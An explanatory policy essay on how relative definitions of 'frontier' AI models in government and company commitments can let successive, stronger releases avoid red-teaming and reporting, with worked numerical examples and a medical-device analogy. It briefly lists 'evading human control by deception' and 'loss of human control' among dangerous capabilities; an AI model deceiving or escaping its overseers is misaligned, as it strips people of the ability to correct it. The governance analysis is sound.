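# Relative definitions of "frontier" AI models and how successive releases can escape them

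## What follows when a model is called "frontier"

In AI governance, a frontier model is one that counts as advanced enough to carry extra safety duties under a given law or company commitment. Many of these documents use a relative definition, which compares a model with others, usually the best in the industry or the best its developer has made. Others use a fixed threshold of computing power or ability, which applies regardless of what other models can do.

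Whether a model counts as frontier matters most in the days before its release. If it does under the rules that bind the company, staff may first have to test it for dangerous abilities, let outsiders attack it and publish the results. Otherwise the company may have to do far less, and nothing under some voluntary commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't frontier.

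These duties commonly depend on the word:

- Tests for dangerous capabilities, which check for instance whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.
- Outside red-teaming, in which people who do not work for the developer try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, put scrutiny by outside experts among the minimum safety standards they proposed.
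- A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards.
- Protection of the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model.
- Reports to a regulator. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, summarises the main laws. Those of California and New York call for incident reports and for transparency reports that include risk assessments. The European Union's AI Act puts cybersecurity and reporting requirements on models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to "frontier".

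If a developer doesn't call a model "frontier", outsiders may have little evidence to dispute that decision. Test results that show a model's capabilities usually appear in its system card, which the developer may not publish for a model without the label.

A definition used to impose a legal duty has to be clear enough to apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule for a class of products without some way to tell which products belong to it. If the definition is vague, some companies will do more than the rule requires, and others will break it unintentionally.

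### How developers build, test and release a model

Models are hard to compare partly because a "model" is less fixed than the name suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides a model's development into stages. First, developers collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. In post-training, developers refine the base model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. They then build it into a product, with filters, a chat window and perhaps web access, and release it.

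Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Sexton compares measuring it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. Several laws set their thresholds in FLOP because more compute has generally produced more capable models and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins.

After releasing a model, developers continue to fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and connect it to new tools. According to Bengio and colleagues, this lets abilities accumulate over successive rounds without repeating the full pre-training. They also report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A developer can therefore sell a much stronger model that shares most of its costly pre-training with the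 old one. The developer largely decides whether to call the result a new model, a new version or an update.

Anderljung and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2023 when they suggested that developers repeat a light version of the risk assessment before any large update to a model already in use. They acknowledged in a footnote that "large" needed a more precise definition.

Arguments over the label involve two kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, that scores every model on the same scale. This makes models easy to rank, so relative definitions tend to use benchmarks. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing, which in safety work is usually something dangerous. For example, evaluators might measure how far a model gets in a simulated attack on a computer network. The two kinds of test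 can give different results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks. They define frontier AI by general benchmarks and acknowledge that their definition excludes such systems.

A developer's published safety framework sets out when it tests a model for dangerous capabilities and how it responds to the results. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments built around capability thresholds. Each threshold is a fixed description of a dangerous ability, and the developer applies safeguards once a model has that ability. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help in making a biological or chemical weapon, then the developer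 will tighten its security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor that use.

Such safeguards apply to a model only if the framework covers it and tests then show, or at least fail to rule out, that it has crossed a threshold. Frameworks generally cover a developer's most advanced models, so the meaning of "frontier" affects which models are covered. A precise capability threshold is of little use for a model that isn't covered, since nobody may run the test that would have shown the threshold crossed.

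### Two meanings of one word

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities and research institutes, defined frontier models by the danger they could pose. It dealt with foundation models, which learn from broad data and can serve many purposes, and defined a frontier model as a highly capable one "that could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples of such capabilities included letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power and evading human control by deception.

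The word "could" matters because the paper proposed duties that would begin before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, and finding out was one of those duties. The definition is therefore somewhat circular, since a developer must first form a view of the danger to learn whether the rules require a danger test. The authors acknowledged this difficulty, and some of them preferred to define frontier development as work that extends what AI can do. They suggested that one way to make this definition precise was to cover models that use more training compute than any system already deployed.

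In practice, even the danger-based definition used being ahead of other models as a proxy for being dangerous. No method could predict which planned models would be dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art models could be dangerous. Their paper quotes an earlier comparative definition, also from 2023, by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. It covered models near or above the average ability of the most capable existing ones, provided they differed from other models in scale, design or behaviour.

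Governments and companies have defined these models both by their risks and by comparison with other models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 described its "dual-use foundation models" largely by the serious risks they could pose. Seven months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen developers signed voluntary commitments that used a comparative definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) paraphrases that definition as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares a model with those that have been in wide use for at least a year, and Brundage and colleagues include any model no more than a year behind the best. Sexton calls frontier models the most advanced "at a given time".

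Some documents combine the two ideas. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a frontier model as cutting-edge or highly capable, then adds that such models "may" also have hazardous abilities. Under this description, a model no longer has to be dangerous to count as frontier.

Comparative definitions caught on because nobody has to settle how much help with a pathogen is too much, and the line moves with the technology. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) expressly declines to set a compute threshold because the boundary of the frontier shifts as technology and conditions of use change. American drug law offers a loose precedent, which Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) raise in *Defining “Frontier AI”*. A company that can show its generic drug is sufficiently similar to an approved one gets a less rigorous review.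 But the regulator has already approved the drug used for comparison, whereas the most advanced AI model of the day may have had a thorough assessment or hardly any.

### Dangerous without being the newest

In 2023 the two meanings covered roughly the same models, but the overlap shrinks as the technology advances. Two lists show part of the reason. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* lists four models at or near the frontier as of August 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. Sexton's May 2026 list has seven, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the earlier four. Those four lost their place because better models came out, though they could still do everything they could do in 2024.

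Let *D* be the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, and let *F* be the ability of the best existing model, which rises over time. While *F* is below *D*, a relative definition covers every new model that reaches *D*, because that model must be better than all earlier ones. Once *F* has passed *D*, a new model can be above *D* but well below *F*, which makes it dangerous but not frontier. The gap between *D* and *F* grows each time the best model improves. Models have many abilities, and *D* will differ between biology and hacking, for example, but the argument holds for each ability separately.

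*F* seems to have passed *D* in at least some areas, or come close enough that developers act as if it had. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no deployed model appeared to have the severe abilities they described. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would give such help. By May 2026, however, Sexton reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their latest models because of how effective these had become at attacking and defending computer systems.

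New models can fall between *D* and *F* in several ways. Better training methods let developers match earlier state-of-the-art performance on smaller budgets, and *Frontier AI Regulation* anticipated training runs likely to produce dangerous abilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance". Rivals also catch up, and the same paper observed that other groups commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. If a group takes two years to match a dangerous model while the leaders move on, its model would probably fall outside a definition that covers only models up to a year behind the best. The leading developer may also release a cheaper model that is weaker than its best one but stronger than anything it sold the year before.

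Letting the line move still has some merit. Anderljung and colleagues expected the category to change as society's defences improved. If software makers use a strong model to find and patch the flaws that a weaker one could exploit, the weaker model becomes less of a threat, and *D* rises. A relative definition would then be right to stop covering the weaker model. But nothing ensures that defences against hacking and pathogens improve at the same rate as AI companies outdo one another. A relative definition can also fail when progress stalls. Brundage and colleagues warn that if general scores stopped rising much, definitions that depend on a lapse of time could cover very few systems, however dangerous those systems were.

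Under a relative definition, can a developer release a series of ever stronger models and correctly say that each one is not frontier? If so, is it enough to compare each model with the last fully assessed one, or does the definition need a fixed threshold of compute or capability, with or without that comparison?

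## How relative definitions are worded

A few words in the definition a developer has accepted determine whether it can release increasingly capable models and correctly say that none of them is frontier. Two commitments that both compare a new model with "the best" can classify it differently if only one counts ties, or if one uses the best model in the whole industry and the other uses the best from a single company.

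### The main texts

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including promises to red-team their models, guard the weights of unreleased ones and publish reports on what new models could do. The White House's full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, limits every promise about particular models to generative models (ones that produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives the example of models more powerful than any then released, and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 among those already released.

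The White House released a second version, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in September 2023. Its promises are nearly the same, but its scope clause compares a new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". It has no list of examples.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), which the sixteen developers at the summit accepted, uses a third wording. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act also uses "match or exceed". The Seoul signatories agreed to assess their models' risks before release, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model. A closing note restricts these commitments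 to frontier AI, so developers have no duties under them for models outside the definition.

The AI industry has its own definition, set by the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum five days after the first White House announcement, according to Ee and O'Brien in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. At its launch, the Forum defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Its current definition, in *Our mission*, is much broader and covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum uses this definition to decide on membership, a different task from deciding which models need a safety test, and deliberately made it broad to bring in more organisations that could contribute.

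Developers' own safety frameworks vary more. Meta (2025) followed Seoul in its first *Frontier AI Framework*, which applied to Meta's forthcoming most advanced models if they matched or exceeded the most advanced models. In April 2026 Meta replaced this with a longer definition in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. A new or substantially modified model now counts if it is "reasonably likely" to be more capable than Meta's existing models "or the most advanced models" in any of three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Meta also added two tests that don't depend on the best current model, one of them a compute threshold. The change log gives the old wording as "exceed", but the 2025 scope clause has "match or exceed", which also covers ties.

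Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* uses "frontier model" throughout without defining it. The framework is meant to be consistent with the Seoul commitments, so a reader might assume the Seoul definition applies, but Amazon doesn't say so. If it doesn't apply, Amazon can decide for itself which models the framework covers.

In its first framework, the South Korean internet company NAVER defined frontier AI as systems with the highest capabilities that exist now "or are to come in the next few years". It placed this category above "hyperscale AI", for which it set no regular evaluation cycle. NAVER (2024) explained that computing power could serve as an indicator of capability. In 2026 the company released a successor framework, which it describes as "service-centered".

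The table separates the choices in the five main definitions. For Meta it shows only the comparison with other models.

| Choice | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | UK and Republic of Korea governments, May 2024 | Frontier Model Forum, current | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose best model? | The industry's | The company's own | "The most advanced models" | Any developer's | Meta's own "or the most advanced" |
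| Exceed or match? | Exceed | Exceed | Match or exceed | Exceed | Exceed |
| Margin | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated, but recent rivals don't count | None stated |
| Released or produced? | Released, going by the example | Produced | Open | In wide use | "Existing" |
| Frozen or rolling? | Unclear ("current") | Unclear ("current") | Open, probably rolling | Rolling, a year behind | Probably rolling |
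| Measured how? | "Overall more powerful" | "Overall more powerful" | "Capabilities" across a wide variety of tasks | General benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities | Ability in any of three risk areas |
| Judged by whom? | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

### Whose best model

A rule that covers only models better than the whole industry's best leaves out developers that are behind the leader. Within days of the July commitments, Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, pointed out this problem in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He noted that the commitments would not apply to any system that was not more capable than GPT-4, which he considered the best general-purpose system at the time. If Google had next released a model far better than PaLM 2 but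 slightly worse than GPT-4, the July clause would not have required red-teaming or a report. The September wording would have required both, because the new model was better than Google's own previous best.

This gap matters more when anyone can download the model. Fist's colleague Paul Scharre noted that Meta had released Llama 2 the week before and that an uncensored variant had appeared online within a day. Meta had signed the July commitments, but they would not have required it to red-team a stronger successor before releasing the weights, as long as that model did not exceed GPT-4's level.

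The industry comparison also makes one company's duties depend on when its rivals release their models. If a developer plans to release a record-breaking model on Wednesday and a rival releases a better one on Tuesday, the developer's model falls out of scope even though it is unchanged.

Comparing a company's new models only with its own earlier ones avoids this, but it can cover too many models. A small firm whose best model is years behind would have to red-team every improvement, including ones that only match what others did long ago. For the industry's leader, the two comparisons usually have the same result, since its best model is also the industry's best.

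Meta's 2026 wording, "more capable than our existing models or the most advanced models", could be either kind of rule. It could mean that beating either group is enough. But "taller than Tom or Dick" normally means taller than both, and on that reading a Meta model has to beat the industry's models as well as Meta's own. If Meta is behind its rivals, the first reading covers each new Meta model that improves on the last in one of the risk areas, while the second may cover none of them until one of Meta's other tests applies.

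### Ties and margins

A definition that uses "exceed" covers a model that sets a new capability record but not an equally capable model released later. A definition that uses "match or exceed" covers both.

Read literally, a definition that uses "exceed" also stops covering the best model once it is released, because the model is then one of those it must exceed, and it can't be more powerful than itself. This hardly matters for tests before release, but it could matter for a continuing duty, such as the July promise to run bounty schemes that reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in systems "within scope". The drafters surely didn't intend those schemes to end on launch day. The wording "match or exceed" avoids the problem, because the best model still qualifies if it only has to match the most powerful released model.

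"Match or exceed" doesn't clearly cover a model slightly behind the leader, since that model fails to match it. But the Seoul definition refers to "the most advanced models" in the plural. If that means a group of, say, five, a model might qualify by matching the weakest of them. The signatories didn't set the size of the group.

None of the five definitions in the table states how much better a new model has to be. Taken literally, they count even the smallest gain. But benchmark scores vary a little from run to run, so a developer could reasonably dismiss a small gain as noise. The definitions therefore have an unstated margin, and its size depends on how cautious the developer is.

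Some rules express a margin in words. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised an extra exercise to identify new threats if it expected a model to "significantly exceed current frontier capabilities". The framework didn't define "significantly" in numbers, which left much room for judgement about when the exercise was due.

The Forum's twelve-month rule lowers the threshold instead. Suppose a record-breaking model came into wide use in January 2025 and a better one in March 2025. The January model would still count as frontier until March 2026, when its successor had been in wide use for a year. A third developer could also qualify in June 2025 with a model weaker than both, provided it beat everything in wide use since June 2024 or earlier. The faster the field had advanced over that year, the weaker that model could be relative to the other two. The delay makes it much harder for second-place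 developers to escape the definition than it was under the Forum's original wording.

### Released, produced and "current"

The September 2023 clause compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", and a company can produce a model without releasing it. A developer could train a very strong model, A, and keep it for internal use, then release a cheaper model, B, that is weaker than A but stronger than anything the company has sold before. B would fall outside the clause because it isn't more powerful than A. Even if B were the largest jump in ability that users had seen from the company, the commitments wouldn't require the company to red-team it or report on it.

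A doesn't necessarily get those checks either. The White House text describes the red-teaming programme as one for "major public releases of new models within scope" and also ties the reports to public releases. The clear obligation for an unreleased model is to protect its weights, so on a literal reading the company has to do that for A but needn't red-team or report on either model. The headline promise to red-team "models or systems" is broader, and the drafters may have used "produced" loosely, so a company that wanted to follow the spirit of the text could easily do more.

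A company could end up in this situation without acting in bad faith. It might find a large model too expensive to run for millions of customers and train a smaller one on its answers. The July clause handles this better because its example compares new models only with released ones, so an internal model can't raise the threshold. Meta's phrase "our existing models" could include unreleased models, which would recreate the problem if a new model had to outperform Meta's best.

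"Current" causes a different difficulty in both White House texts. It could refer to the day a company made the commitment, which would fix the threshold, so the July clause would cover every later model more powerful than those available in July 2023, of which GPT-4 was the most powerful. It could also refer to the day of each new release, in which case the threshold rises whenever a model sets a new record. The list of named models suggests a fixed threshold, but the word "frontier" and the fact that the list is only an example suggest one that rises.

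The two readings gave almost the same result in the summer of 2023. Many models have surpassed GPT-4 since then, so a threshold fixed at the 2023 level would now cover a large share of new general-purpose models, while one that moves with each advance would cover only those that surpass every earlier model. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, which was long enough for the difference to matter.

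The Forum states that the set of frontier models shifts as the field progresses. NAVER refers to systems that will arrive "in the next few years", which is harder to apply because nobody can test a new model against one that doesn't exist yet.

### Who measures, and what

"Overall more powerful" assumes that models can be put in a single order. If one model is better at programming and another at biology, someone has to decide how much each skill counts before ranking them, and neither White House text gives any weights. A new model could be the best in the world at finding flaws in software and still not be more powerful "overall". Fist thought the July commitments probably also left out narrow systems. He thought it was important to regulate those systems, but that too many groups could build them for voluntary commitments to cover them all.

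The Seoul definition drops "overall" and leaves unclear whether a model must match the leaders at everything or only at one important thing. The Forum accepts either general benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a model that leads only on the high-risk assessments would qualify. Meta considers only dangerous areas, and an advance in any of them appears to be enough. The model must still be general-purpose and highly capable, so Meta's definition doesn't cover a specialised biology system.

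These comparisons are harder than ones based on general benchmarks because public leaderboards rarely include the relevant tests. Meta plans to measure a "reference class" of comparable internal and external models and include the results in its reports. But a developer can usually test a rival's model only with the rival's safeguards switched on. A low score on a weapons test may then reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, and the developer may wrongly conclude that its own model is ahead, which leads to more testing. A developer that can judge its rivals' abilities only from advertised benchmark scores could instead overestimate them and test its own model less.

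"Reasonably likely" is useful because Meta can apply it before the tests are complete. It also makes the decision depend on a forecast. Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level to each frontier model, but the definition doesn't specify who decides that a model is frontier.

None of the other definitions names an outside judge either, so in practice the developer decides whether its model qualifies, and the developer would also have to pay for the tests and wait for the results. Outsiders can dispute a claim about released models by running benchmarks themselves, but not when the comparison is with a model that only the company has seen.

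### The case for aiming at novelty

Relative wording leaves many questions open. The best reason to use it is that it targets models whose abilities nobody knows yet. The most capable model ever built will probably hold more surprises than a model weaker than one that millions of people have used for a year, so it makes sense for expert testers with limited time to focus on the most capable model.

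*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts this idea in legal form as an "epistemic element", a part of a definition that separates well-understood models, which pose only known risks, from poorly understood ones, which may pose unfamiliar risks. The paper compares it to the US Toxic Substances Control Act. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States. Any chemical not on the list counts as "new", and nobody may manufacture it without a licence. The list separates chemicals by familiarity, and some of the familiar ones may well be dangerous.

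Even some fixed thresholds were chosen partly because models above them would be new. When President Biden's executive order and California's proposed SB 1047 adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, the most capable models had used at most 5 × 10^25, according to the same paper. A model above the threshold would have used at least twice as much training compute as any of these, a scale with which no one had experience.

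Relative wording also spares developers from repeating work on abilities that others have already studied, and it avoids the need to keep revising a number, which can be slow. In the United States, an agency normally has to publish a proposal and answer public comments to amend a rule, which can take from several months to several years. The Institute for Law & AI paper cites the export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s, which defined the machines by their processing speed. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly, whereas a definition tied to the best machines of the day would have adjusted without revision.

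This is a good argument for giving novel models extra attention, but a weaker one for exempting all the others, because knowing what a model can do doesn't make it safe. Suppose one company has thoroughly assessed a model that can help with cyberattacks and has restricted who may use it. A second company then builds an equally capable model. The abilities are familiar, but nobody can tell from the first company's assessment whether the second company has secured the new model's weights or trained it to refuse harmful requests. "Exceed" fits the argument from novelty better, while "match or exceed" makes more sense if the aim is to control a dangerous ability in every model that has it.

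Relative definitions are also a poor measure of how well regulators understand a model. Under the epistemic approach, a model leaves the frontier category once regulators understand its abilities and risks well enough. The paper acknowledges that this would be difficult to put into practice. Lawmakers would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or a regulator with the power to sort models by a set procedure. "More capable than the best existing model" is a convenient proxy, but a rolling version of it removes a model from the category when someone produces a better one, whether or not anybody has examined either of them. If nobody has tested the reference model, knowing that a new model is weaker reveals very little about the risks of releasing it.

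## How a series of releases can each fall outside the definition

A company can release one stronger model after another and truthfully call each one non-frontier, because a rolling reference rises along with its models.

Number the company's releases 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let *c*(*n*) be the capability of release *n* on some agreed scale, *r*(*n*) the capability of the reference model on the day of that release, and *m* the margin. Release *n* is frontier only if

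*c*(*n*) > *r*(*n*) + *m*

Suppose the reference model is always the company's previous release, so that *r*(*n*) = *c*(*n* − 1). Then only the size of the latest step, *c*(*n*) − *c*(*n* − 1), matters. If no step is larger than *m*, no release counts as frontier, but after *n* steps the total gain can be as much as *n* × *m*. If *m* is 5 points, a company could gain 30 points over six releases without triggering the rule.

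If the definition compares each release with a rival's best model, the company doesn't need a margin. Each release only has to be weaker than the rival's best model on the day it comes out, and the rival's best model keeps getting better.

### One series under several rules

A hypothetical company releases a model called A0 and then six updates, A1 to A6. A0 scores 100 on a general capability scale, and each update adds 3 points. The company fully assessed A0 before releasing it. Its strongest rival is always 4 points ahead. A0 took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and each update adds another 1 × 10^25.

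| Release | Score | Best rival's score | Training compute (FLOP) | Matches or exceeds the industry's best? | Exceeds the company's previous release by 5 points? | Exceeds the company's previous release at all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 (fully assessed) | 100 | 104 | 8 × 10^25 | – | – | – |
| A1 | 103 | 107 | 9 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| A2 | 106 | 110 | 1 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| A3 | 109 | 113 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
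| A4 | 112 | 116 | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| A5 | 115 | 119 | 1.3 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| A6 | 118 | 122 | 1.4 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |

No update counts as frontier under a rule that compares it with the industry's best model, whether the rule uses "exceed" or "match or exceed". Yet A2, with 106 points, beats the 104-point rival that was the best model in the world when the series began, and A6 beats that rival by 14 points. If the rival needed expert red-teaming at the time, it's hard to see why A2 doesn't need it two releases later.

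The Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month delay could change this result, depending on the pace of releases. If both companies release one model a year, each update is compared with a rival model that is one step old, which is still 1 point ahead. With two releases a year, the year-old rival model is two steps old and the company's new model beats it by 2 points, so every release from A2 onwards would count.

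A rule that compares each update with the company's own previous release covers none of the six updates if it has a 5-point margin, and all of them if it has no margin. With the margin, the result also depends on the release schedule. If the company had skipped the first five updates and gone straight from A0 to A6, the 18-point jump would have triggered the rule, even though users would have ended up with the same model.

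Suppose the company also has a model scoring 120 that it uses only internally. If the rule compares new models with the best one the company has "produced", as the White House text of September 2023 does, none of the six updates counts as frontier, even if the rule sets no margin.

### What opens the gap

A relative rule alone doesn't create the loophole. If the company compares each model with its own last release, measures capability exactly and allows no margin, it has to assess every improvement. An improved model can escape assessment when the rule allows a margin, measurement error has the same effect as one, a rival has a stronger model, the reference model is unreleased, or people disagree about what "overall" means.

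Without a margin, the invented company would have to carry out six full assessments for 18 points of progress, and a real company might have to do one for every minor fix. But the margin resets with each release, and it can even let the leaders escape. If two companies take turns at the top and each beats the other by 3 points, neither ever triggers an industry comparison with a 5-point margin.

Even when a definition sets no minimum margin, measurement error can act as one. Suppose each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and a developer that wants 95% confidence before declaring one model better needs a measured gain of about 4.7 points. An update with a true gain of 3 points will usually fall short. On average, fewer than two of the six updates would count, and the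 company could honestly describe the others as showing no significant improvement. But A6's 18-point lead over A0 is more than six times the 2.8-point standard deviation, so noise can't explain it.

This gives a developer a bad incentive, because fewer of its models count as frontier if it measures less carefully. If it ran each test four times and averaged the results, independent errors would halve, a measured gain of about 2.3 points would be enough, and about four of the six updates would count.

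Under an industry comparison, a company in second place is exempt whether it trails by half a point or by 4. The leading rival's models may still be assessed, since each beats the previous record by 3 points and so counts under a rule without a margin. But if the rival never accepted the rule, nobody is obliged to assess its models, even though they still set the level that everyone else is compared against.

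An unreleased reference model keeps later releases outside the definition only while it stays ahead of them. A seventh update at 121 points would beat the 120-point internal model and fall within the definition, unless the company had improved that model in the meantime. The excluded releases would be less worrying if the company had fully assessed the internal model, since the results would give testers a rough upper limit on what the weaker models could do, but the definition doesn't require that assessment.

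A single "overall" score can hide a large gain in one ability. Suppose A0 scores 100 in each of three areas: hacking, biology and general reasoning. The company then makes a specialised version that scores 130 in hacking and 85 in the other two. With equal weights, the new version also averages 100, so it isn't "more powerful overall" despite the 30-point gain in hacking. If hacking gets half the weight, the average is 107.5, and the new version counts as more powerful even if the definition requires a 5-point margin. Both weightings are defensible, and a developer that may choose the weights after seeing the scores can usually find a set that gives the result it wants.

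Cheaper versions raise a similar problem. Suppose the company follows A6 with a small model that scores 112 and costs a tenth as much to run. Because it is weaker than A6, a definition that compares new models with the company's best won't cover it, with or without a margin. That would be fairly harmless if someone had assessed A6, but nobody has, and the small model scores 12 points above A0, the last model anyone examined properly. It could also be more useful than A6 to someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once.

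### The case for small steps

There is a reasonable case for letting small updates through. If A0 was safe and A1 is barely different, A1 is probably safe too, and a full assessment would take weeks of scarce expert time and reveal very little. Gradual release also gives people outside the company time to adapt. They find each model's weaknesses while the weaknesses are still modest, and the company can correct them before the next release. If every update needed a full assessment, companies might save up improvements and release them in a few large jumps, which would be harder to adapt to.

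The argument works for neighbouring models but gets weaker over a long series. "A1 is about as safe as A0" and "A2 is about as safe as A1" can both be true while A6 is much more dangerous than A0. Nor does risk have to rise in proportion to the score. Consider a cyberattack with ten stages, all of which must succeed. If A0 completes each stage 80% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). Let the reliability at each stage rise by 3 percentage points with every update, to 98% for A6:

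| Release | Success at each stage | Success at all ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | 80% | 11% |
| A1 | 83% | 16% |
| A2 | 86% | 22% |
| A3 | 89% | 31% |
| A4 | 92% | 43% |
| A5 | 95% | 60% |
| A6 | 98% | 82% |

The first update adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of a complete attack and the last adds about 22, although the steps look identical on the underlying scale. In real attacks, stages differ in difficulty and an attacker can retry some of them, but any task that needs many successes in a row will show a somewhat similar pattern.

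The old test results then stop describing the model that people are using. Readers of the report on A0 would correctly learn that the model fails at the attack almost nine times in ten. By A6 that figure is badly out of date, but it may still be the latest one published if the company issued no system card for its updates, as OpenAI issued none for GPT-4.1. A safeguard designed for A0 may also be too weak for a model that usually succeeds at the attack.

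People need time and information to adapt, and small steps between releases don't guarantee either. Software makers have time to patch flaws and regulators have time to notice problems when six updates are spread over six years, but they have much less when the same updates come out in six months. If nobody tests A1 to A6 for dangerous abilities, outsiders learn about those abilities mainly from accidents and misuse.

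The defence is most convincing when the last full assessment found the model far from dangerous and the total change since then is small. If experts had good reason to think that serious risks begin at around 150 points, a move from 100 to 118 would be little cause for concern. It also helps if developers run a short set of danger tests on every update to catch surprises early, and if they can withdraw a model that turns out badly, which they can't do once people have downloaded its weights.

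### Medical devices and their ancestors

American regulators have decades of experience with long chains of small comparisons. A 1976 law sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. Congress meant the riskiest class to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Most devices take a quicker route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate.

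According to the FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate and be as safe and effective. Any significant technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate can be a device sold before the law took effect on 28 May 1976, or one that itself reached the market through substantial equivalence, so each newly cleared device can become the reference for the next.

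*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one of these chains backwards from the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves in a metal cup. Its ancestry covers 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 different socket components and 15 different heads and sleeves for the ball side of the joint. The FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study. Metal-on-metal hips belonged to the riskiest class of device, but the law temporarily let some devices in that class use the 510(k) route. Congress told the FDA in 1990 to set a schedule for ending this exception, which still applied to 19 types of device at the end of 2012.

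The chain led back to three hips from before 1976. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) recounts that all three had left the market long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hips. Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, had explained in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. A manufacturer's own decision to stop selling a device did not disqualify it, so the three hips could still serve as predicates.

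The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but according to RAPS no earlier device had all three. The researchers called this a "split predicate". An AI developer could make the same mistake by checking a model's skills one at a time and finding each familiar, when the danger comes from having them all in one system.

Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were redoing these hips at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported a rate of about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined, and DePuy recalled the device worldwide. The difference was visible in the Australian data after nine months, so Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, though they couldn't show that it would have.

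The hip was an extreme case, but long chains are common. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. These typically cited a predicate only about four and a half years old, so each step looked recent and modest. But the typical mesh descended from 33 earlier devices over about seven generations. Zargar and Carr traced 52 of the meshes to ones sold before 1976, and could not trace the others that far because the FDA's database was missing predicates. Twelve descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had since recalled for serious flaws in design or materials.

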